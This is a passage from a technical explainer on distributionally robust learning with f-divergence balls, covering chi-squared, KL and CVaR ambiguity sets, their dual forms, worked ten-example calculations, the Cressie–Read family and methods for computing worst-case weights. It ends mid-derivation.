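# Distributionally Robust Learning with f-Divergence Balls: Stochastic Algorithms, Convergence, and Comparison with Wasserstein Balls

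## Training against the worst reweighting of the data

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a way of making a decision when the exact probability distribution of future outcomes is unknown. In machine learning, the decision is which model to use. Standard training picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training data, whereas DRO picks the model whose average loss is lowest under the worst distribution in a chosen set. In one large family of methods, that set is a ball around the training data, with distance measured by an f-divergence, which compares two distributions through the ratio of the probabilities they give to each example. For the common choices of f-divergence, the distributions in the ball differ from the training data only in how much weight each training example carries. DRO is usually used because the model will be applied to a different mix of people,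 places or cases from the one in its training data.

### What an average can hide

Let $\theta$ be a model's parameters, $z_1,\dots,z_N$ the training examples, and $\ell(\theta; z_i)$ the loss, which is large when the model does badly on example $i$. The standard method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses $\theta$ to minimise the average loss $\frac1N\sum_i \ell(\theta; z_i)$. Every example has weight $1/N$, so a group of people influences the result in proportion to its share of the data.

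Suppose a model has loss 0.2 on nine of ten training examples and 2.0 on the tenth, which represents a group making up 10% of the population. The mean loss is 0.38, which does not show that this group's loss is ten times everyone else's. A second model has loss 0.4 on the nine and 0.7 on the tenth. Its mean loss is 0.43, so ERM selects the first model, even though the second cuts the minority's loss by about two thirds.

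Averages over real data hide groups in the same way. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a classifier to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. Its accuracy over 22,281 test images was 0.87, with 0.88 for men and 0.87 for women. A clustering method then split the same images into 15 groups, and accuracy in the worst group was 0.61. The classifier flagged 98% of the true cases in that group, but also 98% of the healthy patients. The clustering used the classifier's own predictions, which made it more likely to find such a group, but averages by sex, age or race had not revealed it.

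### From one distribution to a set of them

DRO replaces the average with a worst case:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal U} \; \mathbb E_{Z\sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta; Z)].$$

The set $\mathcal U$ is the ambiguity set. Researchers often describe the inner maximum as the choice of a fictional adversary who sees the model and then picks the distribution in $\mathcal U$ that gives it the highest expected loss. The size of $\mathcal U$ determines how pessimistic the method is. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that a set with a single distribution gives ordinary minimisation of an expected loss, while with a set of every possible distribution, only the single worst outcome matters. In the ten-example data, the two models have losses of 0.38 and 0.43 at the first extreme, and 2.0 and 0.7 at the second.

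Anything in between needs a measure of how far $Q$ has moved. Let $P$ be the empirical distribution, which gives each training example probability $1/N$, and let $Q$ give example $i$ probability $q_i$. The likelihood ratio $dQ/dP$ is the factor by which the adversary has multiplied an example's weight, here $Nq_i$. An f-divergence averages a penalty on that factor:

$$D_f(Q,P) = \mathbb E_P\!\left[f\!\left(\tfrac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right] = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N f(Nq_i),$$

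where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$. An example that keeps its weight adds nothing to the sum. Two choices of $f$ recur throughout the subject:

- The chi-squared divergence has $f(t)=\tfrac12(t-1)^2$.
- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence has $f(t)=t\log t-t+1$, and for probabilities it reduces to $\sum_i q_i\log(Nq_i)$.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) omits the factor $\tfrac12$, so a chi-squared radius of 1 in that survey is a radius of 0.5 here.

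The ball of radius $\rho$ is the set of all $Q$ with $D_f(Q,P)\le\rho$. Suppose the adversary raises the tenth example's weight from 0.1 to 0.4 and lowers the other nine equally, to about 0.067 each. The likelihood ratios are 4 and 2/3, and the chi-squared divergence is $\frac{1}{10}\left(\frac{9}{2}+9\cdot\frac{1}{18}\right)=0.5$. This reweighting raises the first model's loss to $0.4\times2.0+0.6\times0.2=0.92$, the highest possible within a chi-squared ball of radius 0.5.

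| Weight on tenth example | Likelihood ratio | Chi-squared | KL | Loss, first model | Loss, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 4.50 | 2.30 | 2.00 | 0.70 |

The second model performs better than the first once the tenth example's weight exceeds about 0.13. A chi-squared radius below 0.01 allows that weight, so even a small reweighting of this data set changes which model performs better.

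A third measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$, caps the likelihood ratio directly. The adversary can multiply any weight by at most $1/\alpha$, with no penalty below that cap. CVaR is then the average loss on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data. With $\alpha=0.25$, the worst quarter of the ten examples consists of the tenth plus one and a half of the others, and the average loss there is again 0.92. In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) interpret CVaR as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the whole.

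An advantage of this method is that it works without group labels, so nobody has to specify who belongs to that subpopulation. Duchi and Namkoong analyse an example where each group's data scatter around the group's own mean and the task is to choose one estimate for all groups. With squared loss, ERM returns the average of the group means, weighted by each group's share of the data. As $\alpha$ falls towards zero, the CVaR estimate approaches the centre of the smallest ball containing all the group means, regardless of the shares. If two groups have means 0 and 1 and shares of 90% and 10%, the estimate moves from 0.1 under ERM towards 0.5.

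### Why the ball contains no new examples

If the adversary puts weight on an input that is absent from the training data, the likelihood ratio there is infinite because its denominator is zero. Whether the ball allows this depends on how fast $f$ grows. For chi-squared and KL, $f$ grows faster than any straight line, and Kuhn and colleagues show that the divergence is then infinite whenever $Q$ gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under $P$. A chi-squared or KL ball around the empirical distribution is therefore a set of weight vectors $(q_1,\dots,q_N)$ on the training points, however large the radius. The total variation distance, with $f(t)=\tfrac12|t-1|$, grows only linearly and allows some probability to move to new points. Most authors who use it add a condition that forbids this.

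The adversary can make one training example count four times as much, for instance, but it cannot change that example or add a new one. A group with no examples in the training set therefore keeps a weight of zero. Wasserstein balls do contain distributions with new inputs, because the Wasserstein distance measures how far data points move instead of how much their weights change.

### A hard radius or a price

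The radius $\rho$ is a hard limit: inside the ball the adversary moves for free, and outside it cannot go. The alternative drops the limit and charges a price $\lambda$ per unit of divergence, so that the inner problem becomes

$$\max_Q \; \mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)] - \lambda D_f(Q,P).$$

Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, treat both versions and a general form that allows a radius and a penalty at once. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) includes this general form among its motivating applications. Either version also has a dual form, which replaces the maximum over weights with a minimum over one or two extra numbers.

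The penalised and constrained versions can give the same weights for a single fixed model. With chi-squared divergence and $\lambda=0.54$, the penalised adversary facing the first model gives the tenth example weight 0.4, as the constrained adversary does with $\rho=0.5$. Against the second model, the constrained adversary still chooses 0.4, because it always uses the full radius. The penalised one stops at 0.15, because the gap between the losses is only 0.3 and shifting more weight would add more penalty than loss. As training evens out the losses, the penalised adversary therefore moves back towards uniform weights, while the constrained one stays at the full radius.

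A hard radius and a penalty also give different guarantees. Under a hard radius, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the loss under every distribution in the ball. Under a penalty, the loss under any $Q$ is at most the penalised objective plus $\lambda D_f(Q,P)$, so the bound loosens gradually as $Q$ moves away from $P$. Neither bound applies directly to fresh data, which never consist of exactly the old examples with new weights. The bounds hold for a ball around the population that produced the training set, and the number of examples needed to approximate that ball is a statistical question.

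### What training costs

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains models of any size by drawing a few examples at random, computing the gradient of their loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the parameters change), and taking a small step the opposite way. Most of the computation goes into gradients, so theorists measure an algorithm by its gradient complexity, the number of single-example gradients it computes to reach accuracy $\epsilon$. If the loss is convex in the parameters, as in linear or logistic regression, every local minimum is a global one and $\epsilon$ can mean the gap to the best achievable objective. SGD then solves ERM with order $\epsilon^{-2}$ gradients, however many training examples there are. The plain method for DRO evaluates all $N$ examples at every step to find the worst weights, and Levy and colleagues give its complexity as order $N\epsilon^{-2}$.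 Much of the research on algorithms tries to remove that $N$. Neural networks have non-convex losses, with many local minima and flat spots, and for these losses theorists can usually guarantee only that an algorithm reaches a point where the gradient is small. For a mildly non-convex class of losses, for instance, *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) guarantees that order $\delta^{-4}$ stochastic steps are enough to bring the gradient of a smoothed objective down to $\delta$.

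### The kind of shift that reweighting can represent

Reweighting suits subpopulation shift especially well. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) describe the data in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten data sets with realistic shifts, as a mixture of domains such as hospitals, regions or demographic groups, each with its own fixed distribution. Under subpopulation shift, every domain in the test data also occurs in the training data, but the proportions change. Under domain generalisation, the test domains are new, such as a hospital or forest camera that supplied no training images.

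f-divergence balls describe subpopulation shift well. If a group's share goes from $p_g$ to $p_g'$ and nothing changes inside the groups, every member of group $g$ has likelihood ratio $p_g'/p_g$, and the divergence is $\sum_g p_g f(p_g'/p_g)$. For example, if a group grows from 10% to 40% of the population while the rest shrinks in proportion, the chi-squared divergence is 0.5, whatever the size of the data set. f-divergence balls are less suited to a move to a new hospital, whose patients may not resemble any reweighting of the old ones.

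Many practical cases mix the two. In one WILDS task, models classify land use in satellite images, and a standard model scored 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. This is a subpopulation problem because both regions occur in the training data, but it is also a problem of unseen domains because the test images come from later years than the training images.

The boundary also depends on how finely one draws the groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports tests on Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs with altered backgrounds, in which the mix of species within the minority group changed. Most existing methods lost notable accuracy on their worst group. For a method that uses only the coarse groups, this shift occurs within a group. If the training photographs include all the species concerned, the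 shift is also a reweighting of examples, which a large enough f-divergence ball would contain.

Average accuracy is a poor measure for such problems because the groups' shares of the data change. Researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, and often an average as well, but papers compute that average differently. The hierarchical-sets paper weights groups by their size in the training data, whereas *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) weights four groups equally. The two averages can differ considerably when one group is small.

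### Where the idea came from

Optimising against the worst-case distribution began in operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics. Kuhn and colleagues credit Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In 1973, A. L. Soyster proposed optimising against the worst value of an uncertain parameter, without using probabilities. Several groups revived this approach, called robust optimisation, in the late 1990s after long neglect. The name "distributionally robust optimization" became standard after work by Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye in 2010.

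Most early ambiguity sets followed Scarf and fixed a few moments, such as the mean and variance. Very different distributions can share those moments, so the sets included implausible distributions even when there was enough data to rule them out. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues instead proposed f-divergence balls around the observed frequencies in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities* (2011; published in *Management Science* in 2013). They chose this kind of set because it agrees with the data, is an approximate confidence region for the true probabilities and, for most common divergences, leads to a problem that a computer can solve efficiently. Control theorists and economists had already used KL balls to guard against errors in their models.

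Machine learning researchers took up the approach in 2016, when Namkoong and Duchi's *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences* gave an algorithm for convex losses that needs little more computation than SGD. Much like Ben-Tal and colleagues, they wanted reliable confidence statements about performance on the population that produced the data, and they used a radius that shrinks as the data set grows. Duchi and Namkoong later held the radius fixed, because collecting more examples from the old population does not make a change in the population go away.

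## How the worst-case weights are computed

For a fixed model, the adversary chooses $N$ weights, one per training example, to maximise the weighted average loss without exceeding a limit on their divergence from uniform weights. With a million examples, this means optimising a million numbers, and the worst-case weights change whenever the model changes. The dual form reduces the problem to a search over one or two numbers, and then a formula gives each example's weight from its loss.

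### From N weights to two multipliers

Write $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$ and $r_i=Nq_i$ for its likelihood ratio. The adversary solves

$$\max_{r\ge0}\;\frac1N\sum_i r_i\ell_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1N\sum_i r_i=1,\qquad \frac1N\sum_i f(r_i)\le\rho.$$

The two constraints tie the examples together, because raising one weight means lowering others and uses up part of the radius. Lagrange multipliers remove this link by replacing each constraint with a price. Let $\lambda\ge0$ be the price of a unit of divergence and $\eta$ the price of a unit of weight. The Lagrangian, which is the objective plus the two priced constraints, is

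$$\frac1N\sum_i r_i\ell_i+\eta\Big(1-\frac1N\sum_i r_i\Big)+\lambda\Big(\rho-\frac1N\sum_i f(r_i)\Big)$$

$$=\;\eta+\lambda\rho+\frac1N\sum_i\big[r_i(\ell_i-\eta)-\lambda f(r_i)\big].$$

Each square bracket contains only one $r_i$, so the adversary can now maximise over each example separately. The convex conjugate of $f$ records the result of such a maximisation: $f^*(s)=\max_{t\ge0}\{st-f(t)\}$. For $\lambda>0$ the largest value of the bracket is $\lambda f^*((\ell_i-\eta)/\lambda)$, and the dual form follows:

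$$\min_{\lambda\ge0,\;\eta}\;\;\eta+\lambda\rho+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i f^*\!\Big(\frac{\ell_i-\eta}{\lambda}\Big).$$

If the weights satisfy the constraints, the term in $\eta$ is zero and the term in $\lambda$ is at least zero, so the Lagrangian is at least the adversary's expected loss. Every pair $(\lambda,\eta)$ therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and the minimum over these pairs is the tightest bound. Dommel and Pichler (2020) prove in *Convex Risk Measures based on Divergence* that this bound equals the worst-case loss. Their proof requires a set of weights strictly inside the ball, and uniform weights always qualify because their divergence is zero.

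The maximisation also gives the weights themselves:

$$r_i=(f^*)'\!\Big(\frac{\ell_i-\eta}{\lambda}\Big).$$

Two conditions determine the multipliers: the $r_i$ must average 1, and the $f(r_i)$ must average $\rho$. Dommel and Pichler show that any $\lambda>0$ and $\eta$ meeting both conditions solve the dual and give the worst-case weights. If the radius is large enough to allow all the weight to be on the examples with the highest loss, the divergence limit no longer matters, $\lambda$ can be zero, and the worst-case loss is the largest loss in the data. In the penalised version, $\lambda$ is fixed in advance, so the term $\lambda\rho$ drops out and only $\eta$ remains to be found.

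One can train a model by minimising the dual form over $\theta$, $\lambda$ and $\eta$ together. This joint problem is convex if the loss is convex in $\theta$, because the dual takes a maximum over $r\ge0$ of $r(\ell(\theta;z)-\eta)-\lambda f(r)$ for each example. For fixed $r$, this expression is convex in $\theta$ and linear in $\eta$ and $\lambda$, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. The objective is also an average over examples, like that of ERM with two extra parameters. However, the $\lambda$ in the denominator can make stochastic gradients unstable, and Duchi and Namkoong prefer other methods for large problems.

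The alternative is to compute the worst-case weights for the current model and use them directly. When these weights are unique, the gradient of the worst-case loss is $\sum_i q_i\nabla\ell_i$, the weighted average of the examples' gradients. The algorithm does not need to differentiate through the weights, because a small allowed change from the worst-case weights has no first-order effect on the loss.

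### How each divergence turns losses into weights

For KL divergence, setting the derivative of $st-f(t)$ to zero gives $t=e^s$, so $f^*(s)=e^s-1$. The weights are exponential in the loss:

$$q_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\lambda}}.$$

Here $\eta$ has a closed form, and the worst-case loss is the minimum over $\lambda$ of $\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\big(\frac1N\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\big)$. Every example keeps some weight, however small its loss, unless the radius is large enough to put all the weight on the examples with the highest loss.

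For chi-squared divergence the maximiser is $t=s+1$ when this is positive and zero otherwise. With $(x)_+$ for the larger of $x$ and 0, the conjugate is $f^*(s)=\frac12\big((s+1)_+^2-1\big)$ and the likelihood ratios are

$$r_i=\frac{(\ell_i-\tilde\eta)_+}{\lambda},\qquad \tilde\eta=\eta-\lambda.$$

An example's weight grows linearly with the amount by which its loss exceeds the threshold $\tilde\eta$. Examples with losses below the threshold get no weight, so they don't affect the gradient. Many papers write this shifted threshold as $\eta$.

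*Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) has an error in the chi-squared entry of its table of divergences. The entry pairs $f(t)=\frac12(t-1)^2$ with the conjugate $-1+\frac14(s+2)_+^2$, which belongs to $(t-1)^2$. The table's general formula for the Cressie–Read family, described below, gives the right conjugate at $k=2$. A program that uses the mismatched conjugate penalizes divergence twice as heavily as intended. In the ten-example data, with the penalty set to 0.54 per unit of divergence, it would give the hard example a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.40. The error does not affect the order of the paper's convergence result, which holds for any sufficiently smooth conjugate.

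For CVaR at level $\alpha$, $f$ is zero for ratios up to $1/\alpha$ and infinite beyond. The conjugate is $f^*(s)=(s)_+/\alpha$, and the dual form becomes

$$\min_\eta\;\;\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+.$$

Examples with losses above $\eta$ get the maximum ratio $1/\alpha$, those below get zero, and any at exactly $\eta$ share the remaining weight. The optimal $\eta$ is the loss that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data from the rest.

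The weights below show how KL, chi-squared and CVaR differ on four examples with losses 2.0, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.1. KL and chi-squared use a penalty of $\lambda=0.5$, and CVaR uses $\alpha=0.5$.

| Loss | KL weight | Chi-squared weight | CVaR weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

CVaR gives the two hardest examples the same weight, although one has a much higher loss. A slight change in the model can also move an example across the threshold, which can change its weight abruptly from zero to the maximum. Levy and colleagues smooth this jump by adding a KL penalty to the cap, so that the ratio grows exponentially with the loss until it reaches $1/\alpha$ and then stays there. The resulting objective is never more than $\lambda\log(1/\alpha)$ below CVaR.

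### The ten examples worked through

The first model's losses in the ten-example data, 0.2 on nine examples and 2.0 on the tenth, have a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.54. If no weight reaches zero in a chi-squared ball of radius 0.5, the ratios average 1 only if $\eta$ equals the mean loss, and the divergence equals $\rho$ only if $\lambda$ is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{2\rho}$. So $\eta=0.38$ and $\lambda=0.54$. The tenth example's ratio is $1+1.62/0.54=4$, and each of the others has ratio $1-0.18/0.54=2/3$. The tenth example therefore has a weight of 0.4, and the worst-case loss is 0.92, as stated earlier. The threshold $\tilde\eta$ is $-0.16$, which is below every loss, so no weight reaches zero, as assumed.

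Under the same assumption, the worst-case chi-squared loss is the mean plus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations. At radius 4.5 this is $0.38+3\times0.54=2.0$. The nine easy examples reach zero weight at that radius, so a larger ball cannot raise the loss further.

For a KL ball of radius 0.5, the multiplier is $\lambda\approx0.83$. The tenth example gets $e^{1.8/0.83}$, or about 8.8, times the weight of each easy example. Its weight is about 0.495, and the worst-case loss is about 1.09. This loss is higher than the chi-squared figure because the same reweighting has a different divergence under each measure, so a radius of 0.5 allows different reweightings in the two balls.

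CVaR at level 0.25 also gives the tenth example a weight of 0.4, and the nine tied examples can share the other 0.6 in any way, as long as no ratio exceeds 4. The dual form at $\eta=0.2$ gives a loss of $0.2+4\times0.18=0.92$.

| Ambiguity set | Weight on tenth example | Loss, first model | Loss, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, radius 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| KL, radius 0.5 | 0.495 | 1.09 | 0.55 |
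| CVaR, level 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Chi-squared, radius 4.5 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.70 |

The weight on the tenth example is the same for both models. This follows from two properties that Dommel and Pichler prove for every such ball. Multiplying all losses by a positive constant multiplies the worst-case loss by the same constant, and adding a constant to every loss adds that constant to the worst-case loss. Neither change alters which weights are worst. With a penalty instead of a ball, the scale of the losses matters, because doubling every loss has the same effect on the weights as halving $\lambda$. Anyone who changes the units of the loss must therefore rescale $\lambda$ to keep the same weights.

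### The Cressie–Read family

Chi-squared and KL belong to a family named after the statisticians Cressie and Read. Its members have an exponent $k$:

$$f_k(t)=\frac{t^k-kt+k-1}{k(k-1)}.$$

At $k=2$ this is the chi-squared function, and as $k$ approaches 1 it approaches the KL function. For $k>1$, Duchi and Namkoong show that one of the two multipliers can be eliminated. With $k_*=k/(k-1)$, the worst-case loss equals

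$$\min_{\tilde\eta}\;\;\big(1+k(k-1)\rho\big)^{1/k}\;\Big(\mathbb E_P\big[(\ell-\tilde\eta)_+^{k_*}\big]\Big)^{1/k_*}+\tilde\eta.$$

The derivation is easiest to follow at $k=2$. Inserting the chi-squared conjugate into the dual form and replacing $\eta$ by $\tilde\eta+\lambda$ gives

$$\frac{1}{2\lambda}\,\mathbb E_P\big[(\ell-\tilde\eta)_+^2\big]+\lambda\big(\rho+\tfrac12\big)+\tilde\eta.$$

One term falls as $\lambda$ grows and another rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\lambda=\sqrt{\mathbb E_P[(\ell-\tilde\eta)_+^2]/(1+2\rho)}$. Substituting this back gives $\sqrt{1+2\rho}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E_P[(\ell-\tilde\eta)_+^2]}+\tilde\eta$. For the first model at radius 0.5 and $\tilde\eta=-0.16$, the value is $1.08-0.16=0.92$.

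A smaller $k$ guards against larger shifts because $f_k(t)$ grows like $t^k$. Raising one example's weight tenfold incurs a penalty of about 830 at $k=4$, 40.5 at $k=2$, 23 at $k=1.5$ and 14 for KL. With the same radius, an adversary with a small $k$ can therefore put far more weight on a small part of the data. The same effect appears in the dual form, where the exponent $k_*$ is 4/3 at $k=4$, 2 at $k=2$ and 3 at $k=1.5$. If one example's loss is twice as far above the threshold as another's, its term in the dual is about 2.5, 4 and 8 times as large, respectively, so the highest losses dominate as $k$ falls.

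Duchi and Namkoong saw this trade-off in a simulated classification task where they gradually rotated the rule that generates the labels. ERM had the lowest average loss without rotation, and the robust model with $k=1.5$ had the lowest under large rotations.

A smaller exponent $k$ also requires stronger assumptions about the loss distribution. The worst-case loss is always finite on a finite training set, but for a population with unbounded losses it is finite only if the average of $\ell^{k_*}$ is finite. For KL, the average of an exponential of the loss must be finite. Learning can also require more data when $k$ is smaller.

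### A mixture of CVaRs

The worst-case loss over any of these balls is also a mixture of CVaRs. In the ten-example data, the chi-squared adversary at radius 0.5 gives the tenth example a ratio of 4 and the others a ratio of 2/3. The same ratios come from mixing uniform weights, with share 2/3, and weights concentrated entirely on the worst tenth of the data, with share 1/3. The tenth example's ratio is then $\frac23\times1+\frac13\times10=4$. The loss is two thirds of the mean plus one third of the CVaR at level 0.1, or $\frac23\times0.38+\frac13\times2.0=0.92$.

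Such a decomposition always exists because the adversary can order the weights so that they never fall as the loss rises. If a harder example had less weight than an easier one, swapping the two weights would raise the expected loss and leave the divergence unchanged. Weights in that order are a stack of flat layers, each covering the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data for some $\alpha$, and each layer is the weighting behind one CVaR. Because the adversary may choose any stack that fits in the ball,

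$$\max_{Q:\,D_f(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q[\ell]=\sup_{\mu\in\mathcal M_f}\int \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell)\,d\mu(\alpha),$$

where $\mu$ is a distribution over levels and $\mathcal M_f$ contains every $\mu$ whose combined likelihood ratios satisfy the divergence limit. This is the Kusuoka representation, after a 2001 result by Shigeo Kusuoka on measures of financial risk. *Entropy Based Risk Measures* (2018) gives a representation of the same kind for a family of entropic risk measures.

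For the Cressie–Read family, the adversary need only consider mixtures where the $k$-th powers of the likelihood ratios average $1+k(k-1)\rho$. *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations* (2012) derives this condition, in different notation, for objectives with the form of the one-variable dual. In the example, the average squared ratio is $0.1\times16+0.9\times\frac49=2$, which equals $1+2\rho$.

Duchi and Namkoong interpret the representation as drawing a subpopulation size at random and then measuring the loss of the worst subpopulation of at least that size. The adversary chooses the distribution of sizes after seeing the model, so a divergence ball does not correspond to one fixed size. Duchi and Namkoong call the exact connection between subpopulation size and the ball's radius challenging. The representation also helps in proofs because a bound that holds for CVaR at every level can carry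 over to the other divergences. Levy and colleagues use it to extend an error bound from CVaR to chi-squared.

### From a group's share to a radius

A practitioner usually has a group size in mind and needs a radius to match. Suppose that a group makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population and the deployed model will face only that group. Every member then has likelihood ratio $1/\alpha$ and everyone else has ratio 0. The ball contains this distribution if

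$$\alpha f(1/\alpha)+(1-\alpha)f(0)\le\rho,$$

a condition that Dommel and Pichler also derive, with $\alpha$ standing for the share outside the group. For chi-squared it simplifies to $\rho\ge\frac12(1/\alpha-1)$ and for KL to $\rho\ge\log(1/\alpha)$. For the other Cressie–Read divergences the smallest sufficient radius is $(\alpha^{1-k}-1)/(k(k-1))$.

| Group's share | KL | $k=1.5$ | Chi-squared ($k=2$) | $k=4$ |
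|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 2.88 | 4.50 | 83.3 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 12.0 | 49.5 | 83,333 |

For small groups the radius rises steeply with $k$, consistent with the argument about large shifts. For a group that is half the population, KL needs the largest radius of the four, because a smaller $k$ penalizes very large ratios less but imposes a larger penalty, $1/k$, for removing an example completely. KL needs a smaller radius than chi-squared only for groups below about 28% of the population. The balls are therefore not nested, and a smaller $k$ does not give more protection against every shift.

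At these radii the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the group's own loss. The ball also contains every other subpopulation of the same size, including the tenth of the data with the highest losses, and the whole ambiguity set for CVaR at level $\alpha$. If no ratio exceeds $1/\alpha$, the average squared ratio is at most $1/\alpha$, so the chi-squared divergence is at most $\frac12(1/\alpha-1)$. Levy and colleagues use the same argument but state the bound as $1/\alpha-1$, which is valid but twice as large as their definition of the divergence requires.

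Chi-squared and KL balls also allow much higher concentrations of weight than CVaR does. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population, and each radius is just large enough to let the adversary put all the weight on that group. CVaR at level 0.1 then lets the adversary raise the total weight of any 1% of the population to at most 10%. The chi-squared ball, with radius 4.5, allows about 31%, and the KL ball, with radius 2.30, allows about 64%. If that 1% consists of mislabelled examples, they can dominate training even though the radius was chosen to protect a minority.

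A radius that covers the case where everyone belongs to the group may also be far larger than the expected shift requires. If the group only grows from 10% to 20%, and the distributions within and outside it stay the same, a chi-squared radius of 0.056 is enough, about one eightieth of the 4.5 needed to cover the case where everyone belongs to the group. The smaller ball bounds the average loss after that change, but not the group's own loss.

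### Finding the weights by sorting or bisection

*Efficient Stochastic Gradient Descent for Distributionally Robust Learning* (Ghosh, Squillante and Wollega, 2018) gives a general procedure for finding the worst-case weights under a hard radius. It first spreads all the weight equally over the examples tied for the highest loss. If this weighting lies within the radius, the procedure stops. Otherwise no weighting of those examples alone lies within the radius, because the equal split has the smallest divergence, so the worst-case weights must use the full radius. The procedure then writes the weights as a function of the multipliers $\lambda$ and $\eta$, chooses $\eta$ so that the weights sum to 1, and searches for the $\lambda$ at which the divergence equals $\rho$.

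For KL, let $\beta=1/\lambda$ and let $\kappa(\beta)$ be the logarithm of the average of $e^{\beta\ell_i}$. The remaining equation is $\beta\kappa'(\beta)-\kappa(\beta)=\rho$. Its left side starts at zero and rises with $\beta$, so bisection can solve it by repeatedly testing the midpoint of an interval that contains the solution and keeping the half where the solution lies. Each test takes one pass over the losses, so reaching precision $\varepsilon$ takes time of order $N\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For chi-squared, Ghosh and colleagues give a running time of order $N\log N$. Like Kuhn and colleagues, they omit the factor $\frac12$ from that divergence.

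Levy and colleagues instead bisect on the chi-squared threshold $\tilde\eta$. At the solution, the average of $(\ell_i-\tilde\eta)_+^2$ divided by the square of the average of $(\ell_i-\tilde\eta)_+$ equals $1+2\rho$. This quotient never falls as the threshold rises. For the first model at radius 0.5, the target is 2. The quotient is 1.15 at $\tilde\eta=-1$ and 3.02 at $\tilde\eta=0$, so the solution lies between them. The midpoints $-0.5$ and $-0.25$ give 1.38 and 1.73, which are too low, and the next midpoint, $-0.125$, gives 2.14, which is too high. Further bisection converges to about $-0.16$.

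Sorting is enough to find the worst-case weights for two of the problems. For CVaR, the algorithm sorts the losses from highest to lowest and gives each example weight $1/(\alpha N)$ until the total reaches 1, with a smaller final weight if necessary. At $\alpha=0.25$ and $N=10$, the three examples with the highest losses get weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the rest get 0.

Computing the weights for penalised chi-squared requires finding how many of the sorted examples keep any weight. If the top $i$ do, the threshold is $(S_i-\lambda N)/i$, where $S_i$ is their total loss. The correct $i$ puts this threshold between the $i$-th loss and the next. With the four losses 2.0, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.1 and $\lambda=0.5$, $i=1$ gives a threshold of 0, which is below the second loss, so the second example must keep some weight too. Then $i=2$ gives $(3.2-2)/2=0.6$, which is between 1.2 and 0.5. The likelihood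 ratios are therefore $1.4/0.5=2.8$ and $0.6/0.5=1.2$, and dividing by $N=4$ gives the weights 0.70 and 0.30 in the table above.

None of these searches takes up much of the training time. Computing one example's loss and gradient typically takes time proportional to the number of parameters $d$, so a full pass takes order $Nd$ time. Carmon and Hausler (2022) note in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration* that sorting adds order $N\log N$, which is no larger once $d$ is at least of order $\log N$. For a million examples, the natural logarithm of $N$ is about 14, far below the parameter count of most modern models.

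## Choosing the radius and the amount of data

The right radius depends on the purpose of the worst-case loss. A radius that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ allows for sampling error when the model will be used on the same population that produced the training data, but protecting against a change in the population requires a radius that stays fixed as $N$ grows.

With 10,000 examples, a chi-squared radius of about 0.000135 is enough for a 95% upper confidence bound on an expected loss. Covering a shift to a group that makes up 10% of the data takes a radius of 4.5, which is about 33,000 times as large.

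### A small radius penalises variance

As noted earlier, the worst-case chi-squared loss is the mean plus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations if no weight reaches zero. A short calculation shows when this formula holds. Let $\bar\ell$ and $s^2$ be the mean and variance of the $N$ training losses, and let $u_i=q_i-1/N$ be the change in example $i$'s weight. The changes sum to zero, so the reweighted loss is

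$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i=\bar\ell+\sum_i u_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell),$$

and the limit on the divergence becomes $\sum_i u_i^2\le 2\rho/N$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\sum_i u_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{N}}\,\sqrt{Ns^2}\;=\;\sqrt{2\rho s^2}.$$

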